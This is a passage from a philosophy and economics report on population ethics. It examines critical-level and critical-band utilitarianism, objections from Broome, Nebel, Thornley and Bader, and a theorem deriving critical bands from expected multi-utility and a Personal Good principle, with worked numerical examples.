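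Spears and Budolfson also point out in *Repugnant conclusions* that other views have similar implications, and that average utilitarianism sometimes favours worse lives when total utilitarianism does not. Suppose 1,000 people already live at −10, and we can add either ten people at 100 or 900 people at 1. Total welfare is higher if we add the ten (−9,000 rather than −9,100), but average welfare is higher if we add the 900 (about −4.8 rather than −8.9). An average utilitarian would therefore add the 900 people with worse lives. So people who reject total utilitarianism for its repugnant implications can't avoid such implications by switching to average utilitarianism.

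### Why this level and not another?

Even someone willing to accept one of these conclusions has to choose an exact critical level. At a level of 4.9, policy B beats policy A by 1,515 to 1,510, but at 5.1, A beats B by 1,490 to 1,485. It is hard to imagine what empirical or moral fact could make one of these levels correct and the other mistaken.

Zuber and colleagues observe that views which disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion may agree in every realistic choice, because the enormous populations it requires may never be possible. That doesn't settle which critical level to use, because the level can also matter when populations are small. A and B have only 100 and 150 people, and a difference of 0.2 in the critical level reverses their ranking.

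A total utilitarian can reply that 0 is not arbitrary, because it marks a neutral life. But some signatories of the joint statement doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context, and a life that is neutral for the person who lives it need not be neutral for the world. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson argued for a positive critical level, as Spears and Zuber note in the journal version of *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2022).

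Defenders of a positive level can point to the argument about Eve. If existence independence is true and adding someone is neutral in at least one case, the same level is neutral for every population, even if no one can say what it is. Difficulty in finding the level would then be ordinary ignorance. But someone who thinks that adding a person is never exactly neutral, because a range of levels leaves the old and new populations incomparable, will reject the second premise.

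### Critical levels for other species

Choosing a critical level becomes harder when animals count too. Williamson (2021) argues in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism* that there are serious objections both to applying one level to every species and to giving each species its own.

Suppose the universal critical level is 8 and no mouse's lifetime welfare can reach 8. Then adding any mouse makes the world worse, however well its life goes. The Sadistic Conclusion also applies across species: as Williamson observes, adding many humans with good lives below the level might be worse than adding fewer animals whose lives are torture.

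Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, examine what follows if humans and animals have different critical levels. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had suggested a higher level for humans, arguing that humans can care about their own past and future while mice and fish cannot. If the animal level is 0, a large enough number of insects with barely good lives is better than any given population of flourishing humans, which Williamson calls the *animal repugnant conclusion*. If the animal level is positive, one human with a bad life can be better than a vast number of insects with good lives, which Cato and Ishida call the *animal sadistic conclusion*. For example, with a human level of 8 and an insect level of 2, one human at −10 contributes −18 and 19 insects at 1 contribute −19, so adding the human is better. Cato and Ishida prove that, if the two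 levels differ and neither is negative, the formula entails exactly one of these conclusions.

Cato and Ishida also question the reason for giving humans a higher critical level than animals. If the level depends on cognitive capacity, humans with much lower capacities than ours would have a lower level. At some level of welfare, adding one of them would then improve the world, while adding one of us would make it worse. Cato and Ishida find this implausible. They suggest that animals may have the higher critical level, and that the animal sadistic conclusion is the one to accept.

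Someone could avoid separate levels by insisting on full impartiality between species. Together with existence independence and the existence of a critical level, impartiality implies a single universal level, and the problem of the mouse returns. Replacing the single level with a range may not help, since Williamson argues that some versions of the range view face the same dilemma.

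## The case for a range of critical levels and a partial ranking

A single critical level implies that adding almost any person makes the world either better or worse. If the level is 5, adding someone at 5.1 makes the world better and adding someone at 4.9 makes it worse. The philosopher John Broome describes a different and more common attitude, which he calls the *intuition of neutrality*: adding a person is very often neither good nor bad in itself, and this holds at many levels of welfare. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, traces the idea back at least to Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome allows that adding someone whose life would be miserable makes the world worse, and that adding someone whose life would be wonderful may make it better.

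Rabinowicz concludes that if there are several neutral levels, adding a person at one of them must make the larger and smaller populations incomparable, not equally good. Suppose the populations were equally good, and 3 and 6 were both neutral levels. A world in which Cain lives at 3 would be as good as a world without him, and so would a world in which he lives at 6. By transitivity, the two worlds with Cain would be equally good. But the world where he lives at 6 is better for him and worse for nobody, so it is better. The argument relies only on transitivity and the principle that making one person better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.

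The economists Blackorby and Donaldson built a ranking of this kind in 1992. They replaced the single critical level with an interval in response to Broome's objection that a single level is hard to identify and justify. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) recounts this history and explains why the neutral levels have to form an interval. Suppose that adding someone at wellbeing level 2 or 6 produces incomparability, but adding someone at 4 doesn't. If adding the person at 4 made the world at least as good, adding them at 6 would too. If it made the world at most as good, so would adding them at 2. Either case contradicts the assumption that both 2 and 6 produce incomparability. The interval is also bounded, provided that some lives are good enough to improve any population and others bad enough to worsen it.

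The resulting theory is *critical-band utilitarianism*. It counts one population as at least as good as another of a different size when critical-level utilitarianism does so for every critical level in a bounded interval S. It ranks populations of the same size by total welfare.

### The band from 0 to 8

Let f(u) = u and let S run from 0 to 8. Rabinowicz gives a reason to start S at 0. If S started higher, adding some people with good lives would make the world worse, and if it started lower, adding some people with bad lives would not make the world worse. The upper end of 8 is only an illustration.

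| Policy | Value at critical level c | c = 0 | c = 5 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 people at 20) | 2,000 − 100c | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| B (150 people at 15) | 2,250 − 150c | 2,250 | 1,500 | 1,050 |
| C (150 people at 12) | 1,800 − 150c | 1,800 | 1,050 | 600 |

B beats C by 450 at every critical level, and A beats C by 200 + 50c at critical level c. A and B tie when c is 5. B is ahead at lower levels and A is ahead at higher ones, so the two are incomparable. An adviser using this band can discard C but cannot rank A and B.

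A small improvement to A doesn't make it comparable with B. If the 100 people in A lived at 20.5, its value would be 2,050 − 100c, and the tie with B would move to c = 4, which is still inside the band. A would have to rise to 22.5 to become better than B, or fall to 18.5 to become worse. A policy for 100 people is therefore incomparable with B if its total welfare is between 1,850 and 2,250. This range is 400 units wide because the populations differ by 50 people and the band is 8 units wide. The range is narrower for populations of similar size and grows as the sizes diverge. Two populations of different sizes are never equally good, since their values can coincide at only one critical level.

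Defenders of a band still have to choose exact numbers for its ends, but small errors matter less than with a single level. Moving the single level from 4.9 to 5.1 reversed the ranking of A and B. Slightly moving one end of a band can create or remove a gap in the ranking, but it can't turn "better" into "worse", because the old and new bands still share most of their levels.

### At the ends of the band

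Suppose someone with a life at exactly 8 joins the population of A. The value of the outcome changes by 8 − c, which is positive at every level below 8 and zero at 8 itself. Under critical-band utilitarianism, the addition is an improvement because the new value is at least as high at every level and higher at some. Under *critical-range utilitarianism*, a closely related view, one of two populations of different sizes is better only if its value is strictly higher at every level. If the range includes 8, the tie there makes the two populations incomparable. Likewise, adding someone at 0, the lower end, makes the outcome worse under the band rule and incomparable under the range rule.

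Philosophers often treated the two rules as one theory, and Rabinowicz called his own version formally identical to the economists'. Bossert and colleagues prove that the rules agree only if the range is open, meaning that it excludes both its ends. The band rule gives the same ranking whether or not the range includes its ends, while the range rule's ranking depends on which ends it includes. The two readings of "better" in expected multi-utility differ in the same way, since only one of them counts an option as better when it has a higher value under some functions and ties under the others.

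Bossert and colleagues use "critical set" for the welfare levels at which adding a person produces incomparability. This set differs from S, which is the set of values of c used in the formula. Under the band rule with S = [0, 8], their critical set contains every level between 0 and 8 except the endpoints.

They prefer an open critical set because, if adding someone is neutral, adding someone with almost exactly the same welfare should be neutral too. A closed range violates this at 8. But it seems just as plausible that if adding someone improves the world, adding someone whose life is almost exactly as good should also improve it, and the band rule violates this at 8. No band with an upper end can satisfy both principles, so continuity doesn't settle the matter. The choice matters little in practice, since the two rules disagree only about exact ties, such as the one at c = 0 between B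 and 100 people at 22.5.

### Bad lives that are not worse than good ones

A range of critical levels can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, because one population is better than another only if no level in the range ranks it lower. If the range includes 0 and 8, the level of 8 rules out the Repugnant Conclusion and the level of 0 rules out the Sadistic Conclusion.

But the band replaces these conclusions with gaps, and Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, describes what remains. On the *Weak Repugnant Conclusion*, some larger number of mediocre lives is not worse than any given number of excellent ones. Eleven trillion people at 0.1, for instance, are not worse than ten billion at 100. On the *Weak Sadistic Conclusion*, adding people with bad lives is not always worse than adding people with good lives. Compare adding ten people at −1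 with adding twenty at 1:

| Addition | c = 0 | c = 3 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at −1 | −10 | −40 | −90 |
| Twenty people at 1 | 20 | −40 | −140 |

Adding the good lives is better at critical levels below 3, and adding the bad lives is better at levels above 3, so neither addition is better overall. This conclusion is harder to accept with larger numbers. For example, adding a million people at −100 is not worse than adding 16 million at 1.

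Gustafsson, who later helped to prove the dominance theorem for a single critical level, answers by denying that the people at 1 have good lives. He argues that a life can be *undistinguished*, meaning neither good, bad nor neutral for the person who lives it. In his theory, lives within the critical range are undistinguished, those above it are good and those below it are bad. The table then compares bad lives with undistinguished ones, so the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, which is about good lives, no longer follows. His theory has no neutral lives, so the zero of the scale can't mark one.

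In *Getting Personal*, Rabinowicz (2022) explores a similar proposal, in which a life within the range is neither better nor worse than non-existence for the person who lives it, though some lives in the range may be better than others. The proposal is attractive because adding a life improves the world exactly when the life is good for the person who lives it. This is not true of an ordinary band, where someone at welfare level 5 has a good life but adding that life does not make the world better.

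The proposal changes how we describe the lives but leaves the ranking unchanged. Nebel points out that adding people whose lives are much worse than non-existence still isn't always worse than adding people whose lives aren't worse than non-existence, and he finds this less plausible than the original conclusion. Rabinowicz himself acknowledges "worrisome implications" for utilitarianism with such a range.

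The proposal also implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, since 9.3 trillion people at 8.1 are better than ten billion at 100. Its defenders reply that this isn't repugnant, because a wide range of undistinguished lives separates a barely good life from a bad one. Nebel tests the reply with a lizard whose whole life is two minutes of mild pleasure. That life seems barely worth living, and only slightly better than a life of two minutes of mild discomfort. To keep the separation, a defender must say that the lizard's life isn't worth living, even though nothing bad happens in it.

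### When extra people hide a loss

Broome regards a different objection as the most serious. Suppose a policy adds 50 people at 5 to A and costs the existing 100 people L units of welfare in total. Compared with A, its value changes by

250 − 50c − L.

If L is below 250, the change is positive at c = 0 and negative at c = 8, so the policy is incomparable with A. The existing people could each lose 2.4 units without the outcome being worse than A. Yet the policy seems to combine something bad with something neutral, which ought to be bad overall. Similarly, if the existing people gained less than 150 units in total, the outcome would still be incomparable with A rather than better. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up both good and bad effects.

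The problem doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Rabinowicz sets out a case in which 1 and 3 are both neutral levels.

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| Cain added at 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cain added at 3, Eve loses 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve loses 1 | 3 | 3 | never exists |

The third outcome is better than the second, since Cain gains more than Eve loses and they end up equally well off. If the starting point were at least as good as the third outcome, the starting point would be better than the second, and adding Cain at 1 would not be neutral. If the third outcome were at least as good as the starting point, the third would be better than the fourth, and adding Cain at 3 would not be neutral. So the starting point and the third outcome are incomparable, and Eve's loss does not make the third outcome worse than the starting point. Anyone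 who treats neutral additions as incomparable has to accept this unless they reject one of the comparisons between outcomes with the same people.

The loss can be large in cases that matter for policy. Nebel discusses an example of Broome's in which global warming kills a hundred million people, reducing their lifetime welfare from 4 to 2, and prevents another hundred million from ever living at 4. If c is the critical level, the world without warming is ahead, per hundred million people, by 2 for the early deaths and 4 − c for the missing lives, or 6 − c in total. With a band from 0 to 8, the sign of that total depends on c, so the warming isn't worse, though it would be with a band from 0 to 5. A defender could avoid this result by lowering the top of the band to 5, but would have to accept that enough people at just over 5 can outweigh any population of excellent lives.

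According to Nebel, Rabinowicz's reply is to accept that adding people has a value that counts against other values. The arithmetic supports this description. Adding someone at 5 contributes 5 − c, which is anything from −3 to 5, and fifty such people contribute anything from −150 to 250. Adding a range this wide is different from adding zero, so we shouldn't expect a definite loss to remain one when combined with it. This helps explain greediness, but it also means that "neutral" was a misleading name for such additions. The reply won't satisfy someone who shares Broome's intuition because extra people seem not to matter either way.

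Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, strengthens the objection by imagining extra lives that contain some happiness and nothing bad. Suppose such lives are at 1. Ten billion people at 100, together with 300 billion of these mildly happy people, are then not better than ten billion people at −100, because at a critical level of 8 the happy population has a value of −1,180 billion and the miserable one −1,080 billion. Moving the band doesn't avoid the problem, because some lives will fall inside it wherever it lies, and enough of them will produce a similar result. Thornley notes that several defenders of ranges are willing to accept greedy neutrality. This case is harder to accept than Eve's, since it compares a population in which every life is good with one in which every life is terrible.

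### Why would numbers create a gap?

The reply to the greediness objection raises the question of what value an extra person has that could count against other values. In familiar examples of incomparability, different values conflict. Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the war, which patriotism favoured, and staying with his mother, which love favoured. The two values could not be weighed exactly against each other. Broome objects that adding a person involves no such conflict, because both populations realise the same value and one realises more of it.

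Nebel turns this into a *Tradeoff Constraint*, under which two options can be on a par only if each is better than the other in some way. Adding a happy person who affects nobody else doesn't seem to make things worse in any way. Nebel rejects the answer that it makes them worse according to a critical level of 8. He argues that ranking lower at some critical level is not itself a way of being worse, just as winning a pundit's praise is not itself a way of governing better.

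Pluralists can point to real conflicts between values, since an extra person may raise total welfare while lowering the average or increasing inequality. But a band of critical levels can also make populations incomparable when these values don't conflict. For example, 150 people at welfare level 3 have a higher total and a higher average than 100 people at level 2, and welfare is equally distributed within each population. At c = 0 the larger population is ahead by 450 to 200, but at c = 8 it is behind by −750 to −600. A band that includes both critical levels therefore leaves the two populations incomparable, even though none of these values favours the smaller one.

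Rabinowicz has two defences, both of which Nebel discusses. The first defines parity in terms of preferences, so that two outcomes are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Different people may permissibly give different weight to extra lives, and their preferences correspond to different parts of the band. Nebel answers that this restates the gap without explaining why both preferences are permissible. The second defence appeals to the personal range described above. There may be no exact amount of happiness that compensates for a given amount of suffering, which would explain why some mixed lives are neither better nor worse than non-existence. This is a real trade-off and the best explanation available, but it covers only lives that contain both good and bad things, so it does not resolve the lizard case.

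Broome prefers to replace the gap in the ranking with vagueness. On his view there is a single critical level, but it is vague which one. His theory uses the same band formally, and it ranks two populations definitely only when every admissible level agrees. He therefore treats A and B as comparable, though there is no determinate answer about which is better.

Broome's argument against real gaps starts from the edge of the band, which is surely vague. For a life close enough to the upper edge, it is unclear whether adding it improves the world or produces incomparability, but adding it definitely doesn't make the world worse. Broome's *collapsing principle* rules out this combination, because it holds that if we can deny that y is better than x but can't deny that x is better than y, then x is better.

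Nebel gives counterexamples to the same principle for other comparisons. If one of two identical cups of coffee gets just enough sugar, it is borderline whether that cup is slightly sweeter than the other. The other cup is definitely not slightly sweeter, but it doesn't follow that the first one is. Nebel concludes that gaps can have vague edges. He also concludes that Broome's theory is open to the charge of arbitrariness, because if adding a person involves no conflict of values, it is as hard to explain why the comparison should be vague as why it should have a gap.

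### Gaps in the wrong places

Thornley has two further objections, both about where the gaps fall. One is that they begin too abruptly. Suppose two lives contain only happiness, but one lasts a moment longer, which puts it at 8.01 and the other at 7.99. At a critical level of 8, the longer life has positive value and the shorter one has negative value. Under the band, a single life at 8.01 is therefore not worse than a billion lives at 7.99, although the billion contain vastly more happiness. A fixed critical level of 8 is more extreme, since it makes the single life better than the billion. The band improves on a single positive level in this respect, but it doesn't remove the jump.

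The other objection is that a band never leaves two populations of the same size unranked, because the critical level cancels out. Thornley compares a turbulent life full of great joys and terrible lows with a drab life of Muzak and potatoes. For some mixture of joys and lows, neither life seems better. Adding ketchup improves the drab life slightly but doesn't seem to make it better than the turbulent one, so the original two lives were not equally good. A critical band can't represent this because each life's welfare is still a single number.

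He suggests that both kinds of gap arise within lives, because the exchange rates between a life's good and bad parts are imprecise. A child offered dessert for finishing a hundred peas may find the trade neither worth making nor worth refusing, and may still find it so after a parent removes one pea. If these exchange rates are imprecise, then many comparisons between lives, and between populations made up of them, are imprecise too. The objection shows that a band can't explain every gap, but one could combine a band with imprecise welfare. Broome, Rabinowicz and Gustafsson have all added some form of incomparability or vagueness between lives to their theories.

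### Making the band unlimited

A wide band hides many losses, while a narrow one comes close to a single critical level. The philosopher Ralf Bader takes neutrality to its extreme by holding that populations of different sizes are never comparable. Nebel, who discusses the view from an unpublished manuscript, describes it as a critical band with no upper or lower bound, so S contains every real number. For any two populations of different sizes, some critical levels then favour one and others favour the other, however well or badly the people live. For example, A's value minus C's is 200 + 50c, which is positive when c is above −4 and negative when c is below it. A and C are therefore incomparable on this view, although every band from 0 upwards ranks A above C.

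Bader argues for a partial ranking without using critical levels. He holds that a life can't be compared with non-existence for the person who lives it, and that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for people. To compare two populations, he pairs each person in one with exactly one person in the other and adds up the differences in well-being. B and C form 150 pairs, and the person in B is better off by 3 in each. A and B can't be compared this way because 50 people have no one to be paired with.

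This avoids the charge of arbitrariness, since incomparability of this sort doesn't require a conflict of values. My height and your intelligence are incomparable because they share no scale, and Bader treats existence and non-existence similarly. But the ranking alone gives no reason to avoid adding a person whose life would be torture, so Bader adds rules for choosing. One is a constraint against creating miserable lives, which sufficient benefits to others can override. Under another, if we decide not to choose the smallest population available, we must avoid any option that another of the larger options *dominates*. To test for dominance between populations of different sizes, we compare the smaller one with every group of the same size within the larger one.

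When all three policies are available, these rules permit A and B and exclude C, as the band from 0 to 8 does. But if B is unavailable, they permit both A and C, because they don't compare the smallest population with larger ones.

Nebel argues that this silence permits too much. Suppose we can create 10 billion people with excellent lives. Or those 10 billion and 90 billion others could suffer great agony for fifty years so that an enormous number of additional people could have lives barely worth living. If that number is large enough, the benefits override the constraint against miserable lives, and Bader's rules permit the second option.

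In another of his examples, someone is deciding whether to have no children, two or three. Any child would live at welfare level 10, as has everyone else in history except the ancient Egyptians. If the Egyptians lived at 9, having three children dominates having two, because replacing an Egyptian with a third child raises the welfare of a group of the same size. If they lived at 11, having two dominates having three. So whether a parent may have two children or three depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

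Bader could avoid this result by considering only the people whom a choice affects, as Nebel suggests. The dominance rule causes the problem, since the ranking itself satisfies existence independence even when S contains every real number. But without a rule of this kind, the ranking couldn't guide a choice when the options all differed in population size.

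## What expected multi-utility allows when populations vary

Economists and philosophers designed the critical band to describe what happens when someone joins a population. Lederman and colleagues derive it from the theory of risk. They start with a set of utility functions over populations and assume nothing about their form, so one might represent average welfare, another total welfare and a third some mixture. They add a principle about people's prospects and a few standard conditions on outcomes without risk, and prove that the functions can differ only in their critical levels.

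### The theorem

Their main result, Proposition 1, uses six conditions:

- *Expected multi-utility*: some set of utility functions represents the ranking.
- *Personal Good*: suppose each possible person has the same chance of existing in two lotteries. If everyone also has the same prospects, given that they exist, the lotteries are equally good. If one lottery gives some people stochastically dominant prospects, and everyone else the same prospects, it is better.
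- *Completeness for fixed populations*: the ranking has no gaps between outcomes in which the same people exist.
- *Pareto*: for the same people, more welfare for someone and less for nobody is better.
- *Continuity*: for the same people, small changes in welfare cause no jumps.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which people have which levels of welfare.

A ranking of lotteries satisfies all six exactly when there is a continuous increasing function f and a non-empty set S of critical levels such that

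p is at least as good as q ⇔ E_p[Σ (f(uᵢ) − c)] ≥ E_q[Σ (f(uᵢ) − c)] for every c in S.

E_p stands for the expected value under p. The name for such a ranking is *expected critical-set generalised utilitarianism*. S can be a single number, an interval or all the real numbers. (With Negative Dominance as a further axiom, which the next section examines, S shrinks to a single number.)

The conditions overlap slightly. When nothing is uncertain, Personal Good implies Pareto, since a certainty of more welfare stochastically dominates a certainty of less. The completeness condition covers only outcomes without risk, but the formula ranks every pair of lotteries with the same expected number of people.

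The theorem comes from a May 2024 working paper issued by the Population Wellbeing Initiative (PWI). *New to PWI's Research?*, the group's guide to its work, lists the paper as a working paper with the same abstract.

The theorem depends mainly on Personal Good. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) defend this principle as a modest extension of Pareto in a companion paper, *Share the Sugar*, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. The principle applies only when a choice leaves everyone's chance of existing unchanged, so people who think existence can't be compared with non-existence can accept it. It also relies only on stochastic dominance, which cautious and adventurous people can both accept. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) had already defended Anteriority, a principle closely related to the part of Personal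 Good about equal prospects.

### From equal prospects to Existence Independence

The proof begins with pairs of lotteries that combine the same prospects in different ways. Here is one such pair, which depends on a fair coin toss.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| J | Bob 10, Ann 4 | Bob 2 (Ann never exists) |
| K | Bob 10 (Ann never exists) | Bob 2, Ann 4 |

In both J and K, Bob is certain to exist and has an even chance of 10 or 2. Ann has a 50% chance of existing, and lives at 4 if she exists. By Personal Good, the two lotteries are equally good.

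Under expected multi-utility, two lotteries are equally good only if every function in the set gives them the same expected value. If a single function favoured K, then K would be better than J, or incomparable with it if another function favoured J. So every function φ in the set must satisfy

φ(Bob 10, Ann 4) + φ(Bob 2) = φ(Bob 10) + φ(Bob 2, Ann 4).

Rearranging the equation shows that adding Ann at 4 changes φ by the same amount whether Bob is at 10 or at 2. The same argument works for any numbers and for groups of people. An unaffected group therefore always adds the same amount to φ, so its existence can't change how φ ranks two outcomes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson assumed this principle, called Existence Independence, but here it follows from a claim about prospects. It holds for each function, and therefore for the ranking as a whole.

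Average utilitarianism fails this test. The average in J is 7 on heads and 2 on tails, for an expected average of 4.5. In K it is 10 on heads and 3 on tails, for an expected average of 6.5. If the set contained both average and total welfare, K would be better than J, because both lotteries have an expected total of 8 and K has the higher expected average. Adding more functions to the set can't restore the tie that Personal Good requires. The simple partial ranking from the start of this report required both a higher total and a higher average. Someone who accepts Personal Good can't extend that ranking to lotteries by taking expected values of both.

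*Variable-value* views, on which each further life at a given level adds less than the one before, fail as well. Lederman and colleagues use an example in which everyone who exists has the same welfare:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| One or three | Ann, Bob, Carl | Ann |
| Always two | Ann, Bob | Ann, Carl |

Ann exists for certain in both lotteries, and Bob and Carl each have a 50% chance of existing, so the lotteries are equally good. The first lottery produces either one person or three, and the second always produces two, so every function in the set must assign two people a value exactly halfway between the values of one and three. A function that multiplies average welfare by the square root of the population size fails this test. If everyone lives at welfare level 1, it gives the first lottery an expected value of about 1.37 and the second about 1.41. It therefore can't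 belong to the set, even alongside functions that treat the lotteries as equal.

### Copying populations and adding up lives

*Replication invariance* means that one population ranks at least as high as another if and only if this remains true after we replace each with k copies of itself. A copy consists of different people with the same welfare levels.

Suppose Dora is certain to exist. In one lottery, a copy of population u lives alongside her on heads and another copy lives alongside her on tails. In a second lottery, both copies live alongside her on heads, and she lives alone on tails. Everyone has the same prospects in both lotteries, so for every φ

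2φ(Dora, u) = φ(Dora, u, u) + φ(Dora).

The same equation holds for any other population v, so if φ ranks Dora with u at least as high as Dora with v, it must also rank Dora with two copies of u at least as high as Dora with two copies of v. Existence Independence then allows us to remove Dora, whom the proof includes only because every outcome must contain at least one person. Longer lotteries give the result for any number of copies. Average utilitarianism also has this property, because copying a population leaves its average unchanged. Existence Independence is therefore what excludes it.

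Lederman and colleagues then apply a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, which derives a sum of transformed welfare from these properties. We can also see directly where the sum comes from. Suppose Ann joins Dora on heads and Bob joins her on tails. This is as good as both joining her on heads and neither on tails, so

φ(Dora, Ann, Bob) − φ(Dora) = [φ(Dora, Ann) − φ(Dora)] + [φ(Dora, Bob) − φ(Dora)].

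Ann and Bob together add the sum of what each would add alone. By Existence Independence, these amounts don't depend on Dora's welfare, and by Anonymity, they don't depend on who Ann and Bob are. Each utility function is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each life, and each contribution depends only on that life's welfare. Because the equations relate the utility numbers themselves, the sum also applies to lotteries.

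### What the functions can still disagree about

So far, each function could use its own curve to turn welfare into a contribution. One might add up each person's welfare, and another the square root of each person's welfare. Suppose two people live at 5 each in one outcome, and at 12 and 0 in another. The second outcome has the higher sum of welfare (12 to 10), but the first has the higher sum of square roots (about 4.5 to 3.5). If the set contained both functions, the outcomes would be incomparable even though the same people exist in both. Completeness for fixed populations rules this out.

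If two functions give different relative weights to one person's gain and another's loss, they rank some pair of outcomes with the same people differently, though the difference may only appear in a large population. So all the functions must share a single f, and each life contributes af(u) − b, where the constants a and b can vary between functions. Dividing a function by a doesn't change its ranking, so we can write the contribution as f(u) − c, where c = b/a is the only constant that can still vary.

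Completeness for fixed populations must be what forces the functions to share f. Lederman and colleagues at one point credit Personal Good instead, but a set containing the sum of welfare and the sum of the square roots of welfare satisfies Personal Good, even though its two functions use different f. Without completeness for fixed populations, f can vary too. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) characterise rankings that use a set of different f, which can represent disagreement about inequality. A later section returns to incompleteness within a fixed population.

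The step that divides by a fails when a is 0, a case the proof doesn't cover. The function then depends only on how many people exist. Lederman and colleagues assume that every function in the set inherits Pareto, but this one doesn't, because its value stays the same when someone's life improves. It can still belong to the set, since one outcome can be better than another if some functions rank it higher and the rest rank the two equally.

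The exception is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the set contains total welfare and a function that assigns each population the negative of its size. One lottery is then at least as good as another when its expected total welfare is at least as high and its expected number of people is no higher. Using every critical level from 0 upwards produces the same ranking, so the ranking has the form the theorem requires.

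The converse is easier to prove. If everyone's chance of existing is the same in two lotteries, the expected number of people is also the same, so the critical level cancels out. The comparison then depends on each person's expected f(u), which rises when that person's prospects improve by stochastic dominance. Every ranking in this family therefore satisfies Personal Good, and the other conditions follow from the formula.

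### Two numbers for each lottery

The definition also has a useful practical consequence. For any lottery, let T be the expected total of transformed welfare, Σ f(uᵢ), and let N be the expected number of people. The formula subtracts c once for each person who exists, so the lottery's value at critical level c is

T − cN.

The difference in value between p and q is (T_p − T_q) − c(N_p − N_q), which is linear in c. If it is at least zero at both ends of a band, it is at least zero everywhere between them, so we need to check only the two endpoints to tell whether p is at least as good as q under that band. The upper end is enough if p has the higher expected number of people, because extra people count for least there, and the lower end is enough if p has the lower expected number.

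Let f(u) = u, and let the band run from 0 to 8. As before, policy A has 100 people at 20, and policy B has 150 people at 15. G is a coin flip between A and an outcome with 160 people at 18. H is a coin flip between 50 people at 15 and 250 people at 15.

| Option | N | T (value at c = 0) | T − 8N (value at c = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| B | 150 | 2,250 | 1,050 |
| G | 130 | 2,440 | 1,400 |
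| H | 150 | 2,250 | 1,050 |

A and B are incomparable, but G is better than both. An adviser offered all three could recommend G without deciding between A and B.

H and B are equally good, even though H could result in a population of only 50. Spears and Zuber assumed this neutrality towards risk in population size, but here it follows from the other conditions. The case of one or three people is an example. Anyone who thinks society should give extra weight to avoiding a very small future population must therefore reject at least one condition of the theorem, and widening the band does not change this.

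A lottery's two numbers can also describe a larger, risk-free population. G has two equally likely outcomes. If the people in both outcomes lived together, there would be 260 people with a total welfare of 4,880. Two copies of B contain 300 people with a total welfare of 4,500. At every critical level c, the combined population from G leads the two copies of B by 380 + 40c, exactly twice G's lead over B.

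Tarsney and colleagues prove a related result without assuming expected multi-utility. They first replace each outcome of a lottery with an equally good one involving different people, so that nobody exists in more than one outcome. They then move everyone into a single state of the world and leave the others empty. Nobody's prospects change, so by Personal Good the new lottery is as good as the old one. Two lotteries changed in this way differ only in the state where people exist, so stochastic dominance for society as a whole lets us rank them by comparing two large outcomes. This works for any lottery with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities, provided that any sufficiently large group could make up an equally good outcome and that an empty outcome is allowed.

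It follows that if some lotteries are incomparable, some outcomes are too, so uncertainty about the right attitude to risk can't create incomparability by itself.

### When the critical levels form a band

Proposition 1 on its own doesn't limit how wide S can be. Lederman and colleagues add a condition that makes it a bounded band, which requires a few judgements about adding a person to a population:

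- At some welfare level a, adding someone to some population leaves it at least as good. No critical level in S can then be above f(a).
- At some welfare level b, adding someone to some population leaves it at most as good. No critical level in S can then be below f(b).
- At two different welfare levels, adding someone to some population makes the old and new populations incomparable. S must then contain more than one critical level. (One such case would be enough, because a single critical level leaves nothing unranked.)

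Levels missing from the middle of S make no difference to the ranking, so we can treat S as an interval.

The judgements can come from different populations because a life's contribution doesn't depend on who else exists. For the same reason, if adding a person at 9 to one village leaves things at least as good, then adding a person at 9.1 to any population, even one of ten billion, makes things better.

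If S contains all the real numbers, no two populations of different sizes are comparable, which resembles Bader's view. Lederman and colleagues object to this with a pair of lotteries in which Ann is certain to exist and Bob may exist. In the first, both exist with probability 1/2 + ε and Ann exists alone with probability 1/2 − ε, and whoever exists lives at 2. In the second, both probabilities are 1/2, and whoever exists lives at 1.

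With f(u) = u, the first lottery's lead is

1.5 + (2 − c)ε.

If ε is 0, the lead is 1.5 at every critical level, so the first lottery is better. But if ε is 0.01, the lead is negative at any critical level above 152, so the lotteries are incomparable if S contains all the real numbers. This is so even though the first lottery doubles the welfare of everyone who exists and changes Bob's chance of existing by only one percentage point. Lederman and colleagues find this implausible and treat it as a reason to bound S.

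The example is a serious problem for using such a ranking in practice, since almost any large policy will slightly change the expected number of people. If S has no bounds, that change is enough to make the policy incomparable with the alternative, however much better people's lives would be. Under the band from 0 to 8, the first lottery's lead is between 1.44 and 1.52 when ε is 0.01, so the first lottery is clearly better. The two become incomparable only when ε is above 0.25. With a bounded band, a change in numbers can still make a policy that improves lives incomparable with the alternative, but only if the change is large compared with the improvement.

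According to an abstract on the Population Wellbeing Initiative page, Gustafsson and Spears derive a complete ranking from Existence Independence, completeness for fixed populations, comparability in at least one case where populations vary, and some further axioms. They conclude that a utilitarian must accept either a complete ranking or incomparability in every case where populations vary. But the band from 0 to 8 satisfies Existence Independence, is complete for fixed populations, and ranks A above C while leaving A and B incomparable. The result must therefore depend on some premise that bands violate. This may be the premise that at least one addition is exactly neutral, which would be enough to fix a single level.

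### Equality in the final outcome

Personal Good takes account of each person's prospects but ignores how different people's results go together. Tarsney and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of lotteries like these:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
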